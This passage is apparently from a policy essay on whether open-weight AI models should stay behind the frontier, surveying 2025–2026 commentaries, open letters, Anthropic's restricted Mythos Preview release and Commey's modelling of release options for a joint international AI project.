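The project could limit the damage by giving independent researchers early hosted access to its newest models, with legal protection if they published embarrassing results. It could also take release decisions away from the people responsible for beating competitors. Commey points out that a developer may publish too much when a release undercuts a rival's product and the harm from misuse falls on others. A joint project would have that motive by design, and much of the harm would fall on countries outside it.

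### The argument over staying behind the frontier

All six rules assume that open models should be somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, disputed this. It criticised OpenAI and Meta for converging on releasing weaker models openly while keeping their most capable ones closed, and warned of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rented capable AI from a few companies. It argued that governments should instead permit powerful open models by default, require independent testing before release, and restrict a model only on evidence of serious risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce.

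That case rested partly on the claim that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. The claim was reasonable in August 2025, but the tests of 2026 make it much harder to defend for hacking. The argument about dependence has held up better, since users with cheap hosted access would still depend on the service's owner.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent tests. It did not settle whether open models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or receive special exemptions. According to Scott (2026), 25 companies and organisations released the open-weights letter on 24 July, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Four days after the first letter's release, employees of frontier companies organised a separate letter, *Pacing the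 Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures. Scott argues that both letters lead to the same future.

The disagreement is narrower than the competing letters suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says his company has never advocated banning them, according to SiliconANGLE. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* replies that his preferred measures, including chip controls and mandatory testing, favour whoever already owns the computing power. A joint project that adopted these measures would face the same criticism, which would be more justified if the project also intended to put its competitors out of business.

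Others think limits should apply to training instead of release. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants governments to stop frontier development but sees no need to ban open weights. He argues that today's open models cannot begin improving themselves, and that smaller developers lack the computing power to use them that way. He works for a company that serves open models, and his argument doesn't cover hacking or biology. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that a law cannot both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse. A joint project would face this problem if its limits exempted open developers, the outsiders who shorten defenders' time the most.

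There is also disagreement about whether withholding a model works. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, but R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this contained only the model, not the capability. Within weeks, two security firms had obtained comparable results with older open models. In July, the UK government still found the best open models months behind on hacking as a whole, so the restriction probably delayed the spread of the capability, though perhaps by less than its supporters hoped.

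Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, instead concludes from the shrinking gap that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. A joint project could pursue that aim without trying to drive anyone out of business, and could then choose its release dates on safety grounds alone.

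Commey compares the main options in a single model across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights immediately with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, giving defenders a head start before release in 31.3%, keeping the model hosted in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Keeping the model hosted was best in 7.7% of cases under a narrower range and 32.3% under a wider one. Commey also assumes that the developer keeps its promises about release, which a group of governments might not. Several of the most important quantities remain unmeasured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.
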